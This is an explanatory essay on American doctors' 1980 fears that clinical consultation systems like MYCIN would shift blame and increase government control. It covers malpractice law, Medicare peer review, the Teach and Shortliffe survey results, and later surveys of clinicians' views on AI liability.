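# Doctors' fear that clinical decision systems would shift blame and increase government control

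## Decision systems, malpractice law and Medicare around 1980

A clinical decision system is software that uses facts about a patient to give a clinician advice, a warning or an estimate of risk. Research on computer-aided diagnosis began in the 1960s. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers often called these programs consultation systems, because a doctor would consult one much as they would a colleague in another specialty. When a Stanford University team surveyed physicians in 1980, hardly any doctors had used such a system. The physicians thought few bad effects were likely, but those few included patients blaming the systems for errors and the government gaining more control over medical practice. These fears are easier to understand given that American doctors were already subject to malpractice law and federal review of the care they gave.

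### MYCIN

During the 1970s, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford built MYCIN, a well-known early consultation system. They designed it to advise on antibiotics because doctors were prescribing them badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study of 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital. Of these patients, 340 received antimicrobial drugs, and a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13 per cent of the treatment decisions rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational.

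The group first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. That meant linking three Stanford computers, and the program would have needed an expert's knowledge of infections in any case, so they built an adviser that doctors could choose to consult. A program that monitors every prescription looks much more like supervision than one that a doctor has to log on to.

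A laboratory often needs a day or two to identify the bacteria in a sample, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long for treatment. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a sample session about a man of 55 with bacteria in his blood. The doctor typed in that the organism was not yet identified, rod-shaped, and negative on the Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad classes. After about fifty questions, the program listed four possible bacteria and recommended a single drug, gentamicin, to cover them all. The dose was 119 milligrams into a vein every eight hours for ten days, to be modified if the kidneys were failing.

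The advice came from about 500 if-then rules. Under Rule 36, if an organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and grew without oxygen, there was suggestive evidence that it belonged to the group called Bacteroides. "Suggestive" meant 0.6 on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The findings could be rated on the same scale. The program multiplied the lowest of the three findings' ratings by the rule's 0.6, so if the doctor was 0.8 sure of the rod shape and certain of the other two findings, the conclusion scored 0.48.

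The program reasoned backwards. To identify the organism, it collected every rule that concluded an identity, looked for the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for a fact only when other rules could not supply it. The doctor could type WHY in response to a question to see the rule under consideration, or HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion. In one of van Melle's examples, the user asks why the program ruled out streptococcus, and the printed answer is that the relevant rule required a round organism and this one was not round.

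The builders cared about these explanations partly because they helped keep responsibility with the doctor. Shortliffe and Clancey wrote in *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984) that a program which explains its reasoning leaves the user to decide whether to follow its recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program without explanations, since any consultant has to justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient. On this view, the doctor remains responsible for what happens when a program gives advice. The legal position was still unsettled, and Shortliffe and Clancey listed liability among the remaining practical barriers.

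MYCIN never entered routine care. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a consultation could take half an hour or more. Most physicians also seemed quite satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. Active work stopped in late 1978, and new drugs soon made the rules out of date. A successor for cancer chemotherapy, ONCOCIN, went into limited use at one Stanford clinic in May 1981. As late as 1987, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants, so the physicians' views in 1980 were forecasts.

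### How a doctor answered for a decision

An American patient who believes that a doctor's mistake did harm usually sues for negligence, which is a failure to take the care that the law requires. The patient has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the doctor owed the patient care, which normally follows from having taken the person on as a patient.
- **Breach:** the doctor fell short of that duty.
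- **Causation:** the shortfall brought about the injury.
- **Harm:** there was a real injury, of a sort that money can compensate.

If any one of these fails the claim fails, however bad the outcome.

Most of the argument in a malpractice case tends to be about breach, or whether the doctor fell short of the standard of care. That standard is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Jurors cannot be expected to know this, so each side calls expert witnesses, usually doctors, to explain it. Doctors therefore supply much of the standard by which courts judge them. Courts have also traditionally been much readier to accept custom as the standard in medicine than in fields such as shipping, where a shipowner who follows the custom of the trade can still lose because the court finds the whole trade careless.

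Suppose a doctor had followed advice like MYCIN's and given full-dose gentamicin to a patient with failing kidneys, and the patient had lost his hearing, a known risk of the drug. Duty and harm are clear. Causation depends on whether a smaller dose would have spared his hearing. Breach depends on whether a competent doctor would have checked the kidneys first, and it is hard to imagine an expert denying that. "The computer recommended it" is no defence in itself. It could help only if experts would testify that competent doctors relied on such a program for such a decision, and in 1980 there was no such practice. The same difficulty arose if a doctor overrode the system's advice, because there was no custom of following such advice either.

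Under strict product liability, which American courts widely adopted from the 1960s, a manufacturer or seller must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. If vials of gentamicin left the factory at double strength, an injured patient would have to prove the defect and the injury it caused, but not that anyone at the plant was careless. A doctor's treatment is a service, so the patient has to prove negligence. It was unclear which rule applied to a program like MYCIN, partly because lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product or a service.

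### Why government control was a live worry

Congress created Medicare in 1965 as federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, along with Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund jointly for the poor. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body of doctors, had fought the plan. To calm such opponents, Congress wrote into the statute that federal officials may not supervise or control the practice of medicine.

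The promise came under strain as Medicare's costs rose. By 1972, its hospital insurance was expected to exceed the 1967 estimates by about $240 billion over 25 years, according to a committee report included in the Senate Finance Committee's *Background Material Relating to Professional Standards Review Organizations (PSRO's)* (1974). Witnesses had told the committee that a significant proportion of the services were probably not medically necessary. Hospitals already had to run committees to catch unnecessary care, but the senators found their work mostly token. The insurance companies that processed the claims also did some checking, which doctors resented.

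Congress created Professional Standards Review Organizations, or PSROs, in a law of 30 October 1972. The law's stated purpose was to ensure that federal money paid only for care that was medically necessary and met professional standards, and for hospital care only when a cheaper setting would not do. The government divided the country into areas and sought a non-profit body of local doctors to review care in each. These bodies adopted norms, such as the usual length of stay for a given diagnosis and age group. If a patient needed more days in hospital, the attending doctor would generally have to certify this by the time half of similar patients had gone home.

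A nurse usually screened the cases and passed doubtful ones to a physician adviser, who read the record and, if necessary, talked to the attending doctor. If the adviser found further hospital days unnecessary, Medicare paid for one to three more days while other arrangements were made, then stopped paying. By October 1980, PSROs operated in 189 of 194 areas and were reviewing more than 11 million hospital discharges a year, according to a staff paper in the Senate Finance Committee's *Proposed Phaseout of PSRO's and Utilization Review Requirements* (1981).

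The AMA made five complaints about the law in 1974, and Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah, who had written the original amendment, answered them on the Senate floor. The AMA charged that Congress had acted on impulse. Bennett replied that the idea grew out of the AMA's own 1970 proposal, which would have put state medical societies in charge. The AMA also warned that norms would lead to "cookbook medicine". Bennett pointed out that local doctors would write the norms, that the statute allowed a range of acceptable treatments, and that a norm only marked the point at which one doctor would explain a case to another. He answered the complaint about the confidentiality of records by citing criminal penalties for disclosure. He also said, correctly, that the law contained no fines, though it did allow the government to suspend a doctor from the programmes or demand repayment of up to $5,000.

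The remaining complaint, that review would cost more than it saved, was harder to settle. A federal evaluation in 1979 estimated that review saved Medicare about 20 per cent more than it cost. The Congressional Budget Office broadly accepted that figure but argued that hospitals passed much of the loss on to private patients, so the country's total health spending rose slightly.

In its report on the 1972 bill, the Senate Finance Committee said that doctors kept the authority to admit and discharge patients, and that reviewers decided only whether Medicare and Medicaid would pay. This was legally correct but less reassuring in practice, because a patient whose coverage had run out had a strong reason to go home whatever the doctor thought.

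The federal statute also protected doctors from civil liability for following a PSRO's norms, provided that they had exercised due care. That condition removed much of the protection, since a doctor who exercises due care is not negligent in the first place. Still, a wary doctor could read even limited legal protection for following officially recognised norms as pressure to conform.

In December 1980, the year of the Stanford survey, the AMA called for an end to all government-directed review. Joseph Boyle, vice-chairman of its board, told the Senate Finance Committee in March 1981 that doctors had supported a programme to protect quality and had ended up with one for "rationing care by placing restraints on costs". He also complained about weak protection for records and attempts to extend review into doctors' offices. The subcommittee's chairman suggested that the government was running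 the programme badly and that Congress could fix this, but Boyle did not think any amendment would help.

Jay Constantine, who had led the committee's staff work on Medicare until that January, defended the PSROs by arguing that every alternative had already failed. Hospital committees had an interest in keeping beds full. Insurers often refused payment after the patient had gone home, and doctors complained of "insurance company clerks" judging their work. Constantine explains persuasively why Congress wanted doctors to do the reviewing, but he does not answer Boyle's objection to federal direction of any kind. In September 1982, Congress replaced the PSRO provisions with another system of peer review, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2011).

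Computers were part of the plan from early on. The Senate Finance Committee wanted review bodies large enough to take full advantage of "rapidly evolving computer technology". A norm that links a diagnosis and an age to a number of days in hospital is close to one of MYCIN's if-then rules. A doctor in 1980 could easily have pictured a computer comparing his orders with a federal norm, though it is only a guess that the physicians in the survey made this connection.

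### Blame, liability and control

Blame is a judgement by patients, colleagues or the public that someone is at fault, while liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A family may blame a doctor for a death that no competent doctor could have prevented, and receive no compensation. A patient may blame the computer but still sue the doctor, because the doctor owed a duty of care. So even if physicians were right that patients would blame the systems, courts could still have held the doctors liable.

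"Government control" is similarly ambiguous. Control of practice is government power over what doctors order or what it will pay them for, and the PSROs exercised it without any consultation system. Regulation of software is power over the company or group that makes the system, including whether a program may be sold and what testing it needs first. A government could regulate the software strictly and leave every doctor free to ignore it. Doctors who feared for their independence would have much more to worry about if the government left the software alone but refused to pay for any treatment that a program had not approved.

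## The Stanford survey of 1980

Through the 1970s, the MYCIN group believed, based on little more than intuition, that doctors would take advice from a computer if the program could explain its reasoning. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the group had for several years considered surveying doctors but lacked the time and money. In August 1980, Stanford hosted a workshop on artificial intelligence in medicine, with a two-day tutorial for physicians. The Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation paid for an accompanying survey, and Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology, joined the project with the statistical skills it needed.

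Teach wrote up the results with Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981). They point out that most earlier claims about doctors and computers rested on personal experience. In *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), Schwartz had predicted that computers would largely replace some of the physician's intellectual functions, and that this would cause psychological, legal and economic problems. Schwartz also thought doctors were wary of formal decision aids because they saw them as a threat to their jobs and standing.

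The few existing surveys asked about computers in general. In 1972, Startsman and Robinson published answers from 338 staff and students at a university medical centre and found the physicians supportive. Melhorn and colleagues repeated the study in 1979 and got almost identical results, but noted that physicians might be reluctant to use computers in clinical work. Teach and Shortliffe borrowed the format of the 1972 questionnaire but asked only about consultation systems.

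### Who answered

The survey covered two groups of physicians. The first had registered for the tutorial and received the questionnaire by post about a month beforehand. Of these, 85 (90 per cent) filled it in.

For comparison, Teach and Shortliffe drew a second group of 149 at random, balanced by specialty, from Stanford's clinical faculty (57) and affiliated doctors practising nearby (92). They also offered these doctors a place at the tutorial, but none accepted. After a reminder, 61 (41 per cent) returned the questionnaire.

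Of the 146 physicians in the combined sample, 44 per cent were academics, 45 per cent were in private practice and 11 per cent were hospital doctors in training. Nearly half had graduated more than 20 years earlier. Forty-six per cent had no experience with computers, but 22 per cent had a great deal, including the design of computer systems, which is probably a far larger share than among American doctors as a whole in 1980. Twenty-nine non-physicians at the tutorial, who worked in medical research or medical computing, also filled in the form.

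### The questions and the scores

The questionnaire began with eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to replacing doctors in areas with too few. Physicians accepted 5.5 of the eight on average, with surgeons accepting 4.4 and doctors in medical fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics accepting 6.0. Doctors were readier to accept a computer that helped them than one that took over work they traditionally did. Teach and Shortliffe compare this with the CT scanner, which doctors welcomed because it gave them better information and left treatment to them. Programs that took a patient's history had fared much worse, despite being accurate and reliable.

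The survey then listed 17 statements about how consultation systems would affect medical practice and 15 about what such systems should be able to do. Respondents rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which Teach and Shortliffe converted to scores from −2 to +2.

The 17 expectations described mostly unwelcome effects, so a high score meant optimism. A doctor who strongly agreed that the systems would increase government control scored −2 on that statement, and one who strongly disagreed scored +2. A negative average therefore means that doctors thought the effect likely. The scale was reversed for the 15 demands, so a positive average there means that doctors thought the feature important.

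### What the doctors expected

The table gives the average for each of the 17 expectations, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers were spread around the average.

| Expected effect of consultation systems | 146 physicians | 29 non-physicians |
|---|---|---|
| More government control of physicians' practices | −0.26 (1.23) | +0.15 (0.95) |
| Patients will blame the systems for errors in management | −0.23 (1.15) | −0.30 (1.10) |
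| Higher cost of care | −0.14 (1.07) | +0.44 (1.09) |
| Threat to personal and professional privacy | +0.02 (1.41) | +0.50 (1.45) |
| Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | +0.32 (1.06) | −0.04 (0.98) |
| Threat to the physician's self-image | +0.32 (1.23) | +0.15 (1.01) |
| Hard for physicians to learn | +0.34 (1.17) | +0.85 (0.95) |
| "Cookbook medicine" and less use of judgement | +0.43 (1.34) | +0.92 (1.14) |
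| Patients will think less of the physician | +0.45 (1.16) | +0.74 (1.10) |
| Unreliable because of malfunctions | +0.51 (1.09) | +1.07 (0.83) |
| Dehumanised medical practice | +0.53 (1.34) | +1.04 (1.08) |
| Knowledge that is hard to keep up to date | +0.53 (1.20) | +1.00 (1.00) |
| Electronic gadgetry will alienate physicians | +0.62 (1.03) | +0.41 (1.08) |
| Physicians will have to think like the computer | +0.73 (1.15) | +1.19 (1.00) |
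| Less need for paraprofessionals | +0.83 (0.91) | +0.82 (1.08) |
| Less need for specialists | +0.99 (1.07) | +1.11 (1.09) |
| Less efficient use of the physician's time | +1.05 (0.84) | +1.56 (0.58) |

The physicians' scores were below zero only for government control, blame and cost. The average over all 17 items was +0.42, so on the whole they did not expect the systems to do much harm. They did not expect to lose work or standing, although Schwartz and others had attributed that fear to them.

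Even the three negative averages are small. A score of −0.26 is about a quarter of the way from "not sure" to "somewhat agree". The paper does not report how many doctors gave each answer, but an invented group of 100 doctors can match the survey's average of −0.26 and standard deviation of 1.23. In this group, 17 strongly agree that government control would increase, 32 somewhat agree, 20 are unsure, 22 somewhat disagree and 9 strongly disagree. Just under half expect more control, and nearly a third disagree. Other splits could produce the same two figures, but none would mean that nearly all doctors expected more control.

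The doctors were even more divided on privacy. It counts as one of the 14 effects they thought unlikely, but the average answer was almost zero. The standard deviation was 1.41, which is what an even spread across all five answers would produce.

The non-physicians are a useful comparison because they had no medical practice for the government to control. They slightly disagreed that control would increase, and disagreed more clearly that costs would rise. But they too expected patients to blame the systems, the only statement on which both groups averaged below zero. Some of them worked in medical computing, so the blame would have fallen on programs like their own. There were only 29 non-physicians, however, so these differences are weak evidence.

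### How firm the averages are

With averages this close to zero, chance is an obvious worry. The usual check is the standard error, which estimates how far an average would typically stray by luck if someone drew repeated random samples of the same size. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

- **Government control:** 1.23 / √146 ≈ 0.10, so the average lies about 2.5 standard errors below zero.
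- **Blame:** 1.15 / √146 ≈ 0.10, which puts the average about 2.4 standard errors below zero.
- **Cost:** 1.07 / √146 ≈ 0.09, or about 1.6 standard errors below zero.

The averages for government control and blame are at least two standard errors from zero, so by the common rule of thumb they are unlikely to be due to chance. The average for cost is closer to zero and could well be due to chance. However, the survey had 17 statements, so one or two averages may be two standard errors from zero by chance alone. A strict correction for this would require about three standard errors, and none of the averages for the three fears is that far from zero.

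The evidence for a gap between blame and legal trouble is stronger. Doctors on average expected patients to blame the systems (−0.23) but did not expect serious legal and ethical problems (+0.32). The difference of 0.55 is at least three standard errors, whatever the correlation between the two sets of answers. So these doctors did distinguish patients' blame from lawsuits, or at least from serious legal problems.

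These calculations assume a random sample, which the survey did not have. Of the 146 physicians, 58 per cent had signed up for a course on medical computing. In the comparison group, 88 of the 149 doctors never replied, so their views are unknown. If those 88 had averaged +0.43 on government control, including them would have brought the overall figure to zero. The standard error does not account for such gaps, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same problem.

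The survey probably understated the fear of government control. Doctors who had registered for the tutorial were more optimistic overall than those who had not, so a typical group of American doctors would probably have been more pessimistic than this one. The paper does not compare registered and unregistered doctors on the question of blame, so the direction of any error there is harder to guess.

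Teach and Shortliffe are not quite consistent about how far their results apply. In a footnote they write that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because nearly all the tutorial physicians were academics or had academic ties and the comparison group came from a similar population. Yet in their recommendations they see no reason why a national survey would produce very different results. The footnote is the better guide, because private practitioners and doctors who did not attend the tutorial were less optimistic, and Teach and Shortliffe themselves describe these groups as the majority of the profession.

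### What it meant to expect blame

The blame statement was that consultation systems "will be blamed by patients for errors in management", where "management" means the treatment of patients. It does not specify whether patients will also blame the doctor, so it is not obvious why a doctor should have been afraid of it.

Doctors who agreed with the statement may have worried that patients would say a machine had treated them, and would lose confidence in the practice or sue the doctor anyway. They might also have had a less selfish worry, that patients would blame a good program for bad outcomes no one could have prevented, and doctors would then have to give up a useful tool.

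But a doctor could also have agreed with some relief, because if something went wrong, the patient would be angry at the computer instead of the person who had to face the family. The phrase "errors in management" could refer to bad advice from the program or to the doctor's own mistake, blamed on the program. A doctor who expected the second might have thought it unfair to blame the program, but convenient for the profession.

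Teach and Shortliffe scored agreement as a negative expectation, and they describe the result as an expectation that patients will blame the program for ineffective treatment decisions. This scoring counts blame as a bad effect but does not show who would be harmed. On average, the same doctors did not expect patients to think less of physicians (+0.45), nor did they expect serious legal trouble. Together, these averages suggest that doctors expected patients to complain about the computer but continue to trust their doctors. However, these are averages, and the published figures do not rule out the possibility that the doctors who expected blame also expected lawsuits.

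Choosing between the readings would require questions that the survey did not include, such as whether patients would blame the doctor less if a computer had advised the treatment, or more if the doctor had ignored a computer's correct advice. Patients would also have to answer these questions themselves, because the Stanford answers are only doctors' predictions of how patients would behave. Cruickshank, in *Computers in medicine*, gave a questionnaire on medical computers to 229 hospital outpatients and 416 patients at a general practice. Those who had experience of a diagnostic computer or a personal computer were more favourable. If attitudes depend on experience, doctors in 1980 were predicting the reactions of patients who had mostly never encountered such a system, and whose views might change once they had.

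### A tool, but never the standard

Doctors rated explaining its decisions as the most important thing a consultation system should be able to do (+1.42), followed by being available at any time and place (+1.14) and showing an understanding of its own medical knowledge (+0.99). They also wanted the systems to make tests and treatments more cost-efficient (+0.85), although they expected them to raise the cost of care. Teach and Shortliffe suggest that this expectation reflected experience with earlier technologies, which had usually cost more at first.

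Doctors gave negative scores to the demands that a system never make an error in treatment (−0.25) and never make a wrong diagnosis (−0.45). So they were willing to use programs that sometimes made mistakes, but they expected patients to be less forgiving of the results.

The doctors responded more negatively to the idea that the systems "should become the standard for acceptable medical practice" than to any other statement in the survey. Their mean score was −0.80, with a standard deviation of 1.13, more than eight standard errors below zero. The non-physicians averaged exactly zero. Officially, a negative score on a demand meant only that the feature was unimportant, but that reading fits the scores on perfect accuracy better than it fits this one. A doctor who strongly disagrees that computers should set the standard probably opposes the idea, and Teach and Shortliffe interpret the answers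 that way.

If a program's advice became the legal standard of care, a doctor who overrode it would be at a disadvantage in any lawsuit. At least one legal article of the period, *Removing some impediments to development of America's third and fourth-generation health care*, predicted that the profession or the courts would eventually make computer use part of due care in some situations, though it considered the risk of liability for not using one fairly remote at the time. A doctor could therefore be calm about malpractice in the near term (+0.32 on legal problems) and still firmly oppose any rule that gave the computer's opinion legal weight (−0.80 on the standard).

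The doctors surveyed rejected a system with authority over them, whoever gave it that authority. They mostly accepted computers as aids, wanted the programs to justify their advice, and did not expect the programs to force doctors to think like machines.

### Which fears went together

Answers to one half of the statements in each scale matched answers to the other half only moderately well (the correlations were 0.83 for expectations and 0.70 for demands, where 1 would be a perfect match). This suggested that each scale was measuring more than one attitude, so Teach and Shortliffe ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements on which people's answers tend to rise and fall together.

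It produced five groups. One contained the most valued demands, such as explanation and common sense; another contained the two demands for perfect accuracy; and a third dealt with the need for specialists and other staff. The remaining two were about feared effects. Teach and Shortliffe interpret one as concern about the individual doctor, since it included difficulty of learning, off-putting gadgetry and wasted time. They interpret the other as concern about medical practice in general, and it included:

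- government control of practices
- threats to privacy
- serious legal and ethical problems
- threats to the physician's self-image
- cookbook medicine
- loss of standing with patients
- dehumanised practice

Doctors who expected more government control thus also tended to expect legal trouble, prying and medicine by recipe. The American Medical Association had made much the same complaints about the PSROs, the federal review bodies of the 1970s. In 1977 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, had also set out federal policy alternatives for medical information systems, in a report that discussed malpractice litigation and the confidentiality of patient data. Doctors may have seen consultation systems as an extension of federal review, but this is only a plausible guess, because the questionnaire did not ask them how such a system would increase government control.

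The statements about blame and cost were in none of the five groups. Doctors' expectation of blame was therefore not closely tied to the general suspicion that linked government control with lawsuits. This is some evidence, though not strong, against treating "blame and control" as a single fear. The five groups accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the answers, and three other expectations, including unreliable computers, also belonged to no group. The weakest link that the paper reports between a statement and the group about medical practice was 0.41, out of a maximum of 1, so blame could still have had a weaker connection to that group.

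### Private doctors and the effect of teaching

Academic doctors were more optimistic than private practitioners. Over all 17 expectations, academics averaged +0.55, doctors in training +0.64 and private practitioners +0.22. Teach and Shortliffe say in the text of the paper that private practitioners tended to hold slightly negative expectations, but their table contradicts this, and the table is the better source. With about 66 private practitioners and a standard deviation of 0.59, an average of +0.22 is about three standard errors above zero, which means that they were mildly optimistic.

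The difference between private doctors and medical school faculty extended to the group of fears that included government control. This is not surprising, since a private practitioner had more independence to lose than a salaried faculty member. The paper does not give separate figures for the statement about control, so it is unclear how strongly private doctors felt about it.

Doctors with extensive computer experience were also more optimistic, averaging +0.63, compared with +0.24 for those with little or none. Optimism did not decline steadily with age. The most recent graduates were the most optimistic (+0.59) and those 10 to 20 years out of medical school the least (+0.18), with the oldest group in between (+0.39).

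The tutorial tested a possible explanation of these results, that doctors feared the systems mostly because they were unfamiliar and that teaching would cure the fear. Fifteen physicians and computer scientists who worked on consultation systems explained the technology over two days, and half the participants then filled in the questionnaire again. Their average self-rated knowledge of computing rose from 15.0 to 25.5. Their average score for demands also rose, from +0.44 to +0.72, perhaps because they had a better idea of what to ask for. Their expectations did not change overall.

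Teach and Shortliffe had feared that expectations would fall once doctors heard about the difficulties, so this result was partly good news. But it also left them with no evidence that teaching would ease the fears. The original correlation between knowledge and optimism was only 0.26, so knowledge accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in optimism. Even that correlation may have arisen because doctors who liked computers chose to learn about them.

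The test was weak because those who attended the course were already hopeful and only about 40 of them answered the survey twice. Still, it makes sense that a course on computing would not settle a question about government, because a doctor can understand how a program reaches its advice and still suspect that an official will one day require doctors to follow it.

### What designers could do about it

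Teach and Shortliffe accept that worries such as increased government control "defy direct attention by the medical computing researcher". They hoped at most that designers who knew about these worries would make more sensitive choices and introduce their systems more tactfully. This is fair, since no programmer could stop Congress from passing a law, but it slightly understates the designers' influence. The prescription monitor that MYCIN's builders first planned would have been much more useful to a health official than the adviser they built.

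Their five recommendations deal with what designers could control:

1. **Change clinical routine as little as possible.** Ideally, the system should replace a task that the doctor already does, and be available where the doctor makes decisions.
2. **Work on how the program interacts with doctors.** It should explain its advice persuasively, show common sense, be easy to update and be easy to use.
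3. **Do not aim for perfect accuracy.** Doctors will accept a program that performs as well as a human expert, provided that it also interacts well.
4. **Choose suitable tests of success.** Cost may matter less if the system clearly improves care.
5. **Take account of doctors' concerns and demands,** because a single shortcoming can make a good system unacceptable.

Building a program into the ordering of tests and drugs, as the first recommendation proposes, saves the doctor time, but it also puts the program where a payer would want to put a check.

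When Shortliffe and Clancey summarised the survey three years later, they listed six features that doctors wanted and reported that many doctors expected the systems to benefit medicine. They left out the expectations about government control and blame.

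## Surveys of doctors since 1986

In *Why doctors don't use computers*, Anderson and colleagues (1986) surveyed 148 medical students, 141 residents (doctors in hospital training) and 644 practising physicians. They covered far more doctors than the Stanford survey published five years earlier and found much the same worries. The physicians recognised that computers could improve patient care, but they worried about more control by government and hospitals, threats to privacy, and legal and ethical problems.

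The legal worry is a little surprising, since the Stanford doctors had on average not expected serious legal problems, but doctors can worry about a lawsuit they think unlikely. Anderson and colleagues also asked about computers in medicine generally, while Teach and Shortliffe had asked only about consultation systems. This may be why hospitals now appeared alongside the government. A hospital information system can record what each doctor orders, and a manager can use that record even if the computer never gives advice.

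All three groups were unsure how computers would affect the doctor's traditional role and the organisation of practice, but practising physicians were more worried than students and residents. The Stanford answers had followed a similar pattern.

Anderson and colleagues could also compare attitudes with behaviour, which the Stanford survey could not do. They found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital information system, and suggest this may be a major reason clinical computing spread slowly. Doctors may also have come to like the system by using it. Attitudes were somewhat independent of earlier computer experience, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because general experience with computers is not the same as daily use of one hospital's system.

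### Does experience remove the worries?

For *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers* (1993), Munday and Young sent a questionnaire to 846 consultants, the senior specialists in British hospitals, and 471 (56 per cent) replied. Like Teach and Shortliffe, they divided attitudes into demands and expectations. Computer users and non-users wanted very similar things from information systems, but non-users had more negative expectations. Munday and Young assume that the systems will succeed more often if non-users come to think like users.

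However, consultants may have avoided computers because they already disliked them, in which case making them use one would not necessarily change their minds. Munday and Young were interested in systems for medical audit (checking doctors' work against a standard), resource management and clinical protocols, so consultants arguably had good reason to expect that such systems would give managers more control.

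More recent studies also find that clinicians with experience of these systems tend to view them more favourably. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 510 people, 78 per cent of them in Europe. Respondents who already knew of or had used clinical AI had about half the odds of seeing ethical problems in it. *Exploring the role of professional identity* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 131 studies of clinical decision systems and concluded that clinicians felt better about a system's effect on their professional role as its introduction progressed. Months of use may change doctors' expectations more than the two-day Stanford tutorial, which left them unchanged.

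### From patients' blame to legal liability

The Stanford physicians expected patients to blame the computer. None of the later studies described here reports on that expectation. Researchers asked instead about legal responsibility, and the doctors they interviewed worried about their own liability.

*What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?* (Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 13 doctors, eight nurses, five managers and four computing staff, conducted between 2014 and 2016 at four Italian hospitals, two of which had a decision system. Some interviewees feared that judges or lawyers with no medical expertise would measure a doctor's actions against the system's advice and ignore everything else that goes into a clinical decision. Doctors would then have to follow the advice to protect themselves.

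A physician at an orthopaedic hospital without a decision system called the technology "a double-edged sword" because a judge might ask why a doctor had not used it, even if the patient came to harm for an unrelated reason. At a cancer hospital that already had a system, a member of the computing staff said doctors wanted to know what would happen if they rejected its recommendation. Legal concerns could therefore persist after a hospital adopts a system, although the doctors quoted from the two hospitals with systems were mostly positive and complained about useless alerts rather than legal risk.

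This fear is less about blame from patients than about a computer setting the standard of practice, the idea that the Stanford doctors rejected most firmly. Thirteen doctors are too few to show how common the fear is, but their interviews explain it much better than a score on a five-point scale. Liberati and colleagues recommend that hospitals clarify the legal position and tell doctors how to record when they don't follow a system's advice.

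A survey that Theilen and colleagues ran between January and July 2023, answered mostly by anaesthetists, gives some idea of how many clinicians find the law unclear. Only 41.6 per cent thought that responsibilities and liabilities were clear, and that figure includes the 20.4 per cent who only "somewhat" agreed. About 46 per cent disagreed to some degree. Yet 94.7 per cent were willing to use an AI decision system, so most of those who found the law unclear did not see that as a reason to refuse.

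Petkus, Hoogewerf and Wyatt surveyed senior UK physicians through specialist medical societies and published the results in 2020. In *AI and clinicians growing together*, Curiello, Chapman and Wyatt (2026) summarise those results as cautious optimism, along with concerns about legal risk, unclear regulation, insufficient testing and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

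The newest American figures come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which uses the association's term for AI. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 and asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. The table shows the average ranks from the 1,419 who answered.

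| Regulatory action | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Monitoring of products after they go on sale | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI medical devices, for example by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
| More requirements for insurers that use AI to decide whether care is necessary | 4.4 |
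| More requirements for patients' consent | 4.7 |
| More requirements to tell patients about the use of AI | 4.8 |

Liability ranked highest overall, and 31 per cent of the physicians put it first. If they had ranked the seven actions at random, each would have averaged 4.0, and about 14 per cent of physicians would have put it first. Doctors clearly care about liability, but the question was about what they wanted from regulators, so the answers don't show how many expect a lawsuit or whether they think the doctor or the developer should pay.

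Doctors disagree about who should be liable. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, describes a study in Oman whose participants favoured shared liability between doctors and manufacturers, and an international survey whose respondents placed primary responsibility on the doctors who use AI. Some German physicians even expected AI to lower their malpractice risk, for example by better documenting how they reached a decision. Others, in *Future Medical Artificial Intelligence Application Requirements and Expectations of Physicians*, wanted clear liability rules before they used AI on patients. Both views make sense, since the record could help the defence if it shows that the doctor followed good advice, or the patient's lawyer if it shows that the doctor overrode the system.

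Researchers still don't often ask about liability. Only three of the studies in that systematic review, or 3 per cent, mentioned malpractice. Curiello and colleagues used the 2020 British survey as their model, but legal liability is not among the seven risks in their main analysis, which include harm to patients and loss of privacy.

### Little concern in western China

Zhu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found almost no concern about liability in Lanzhou, the capital of China's poorest province. In January 2024 they collected 166 valid questionnaires from hospital staff and medical students, and also held 16 interviews at a teaching hospital. On a scale from 1 to 5, perceived risk averaged 1.86 among those who intended to use AI decision systems and 1.90 among those who did not. This measure of risk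 covered both harm to the patient and legal trouble for the doctor, so the interviews are better evidence on liability.

One doctor explained that people could hardly develop concerns about a system they knew almost nothing about. The hospital had barely introduced such systems, and most interviewed practitioners had learned about them from outside sources such as websites. Zhu and colleagues contrast this lack of concern with the attitudes of physicians outside China. Clear legal protection does not explain it, since they describe the legal risk for a doctor who relies on a hospital's system as uncertain under Chinese law.

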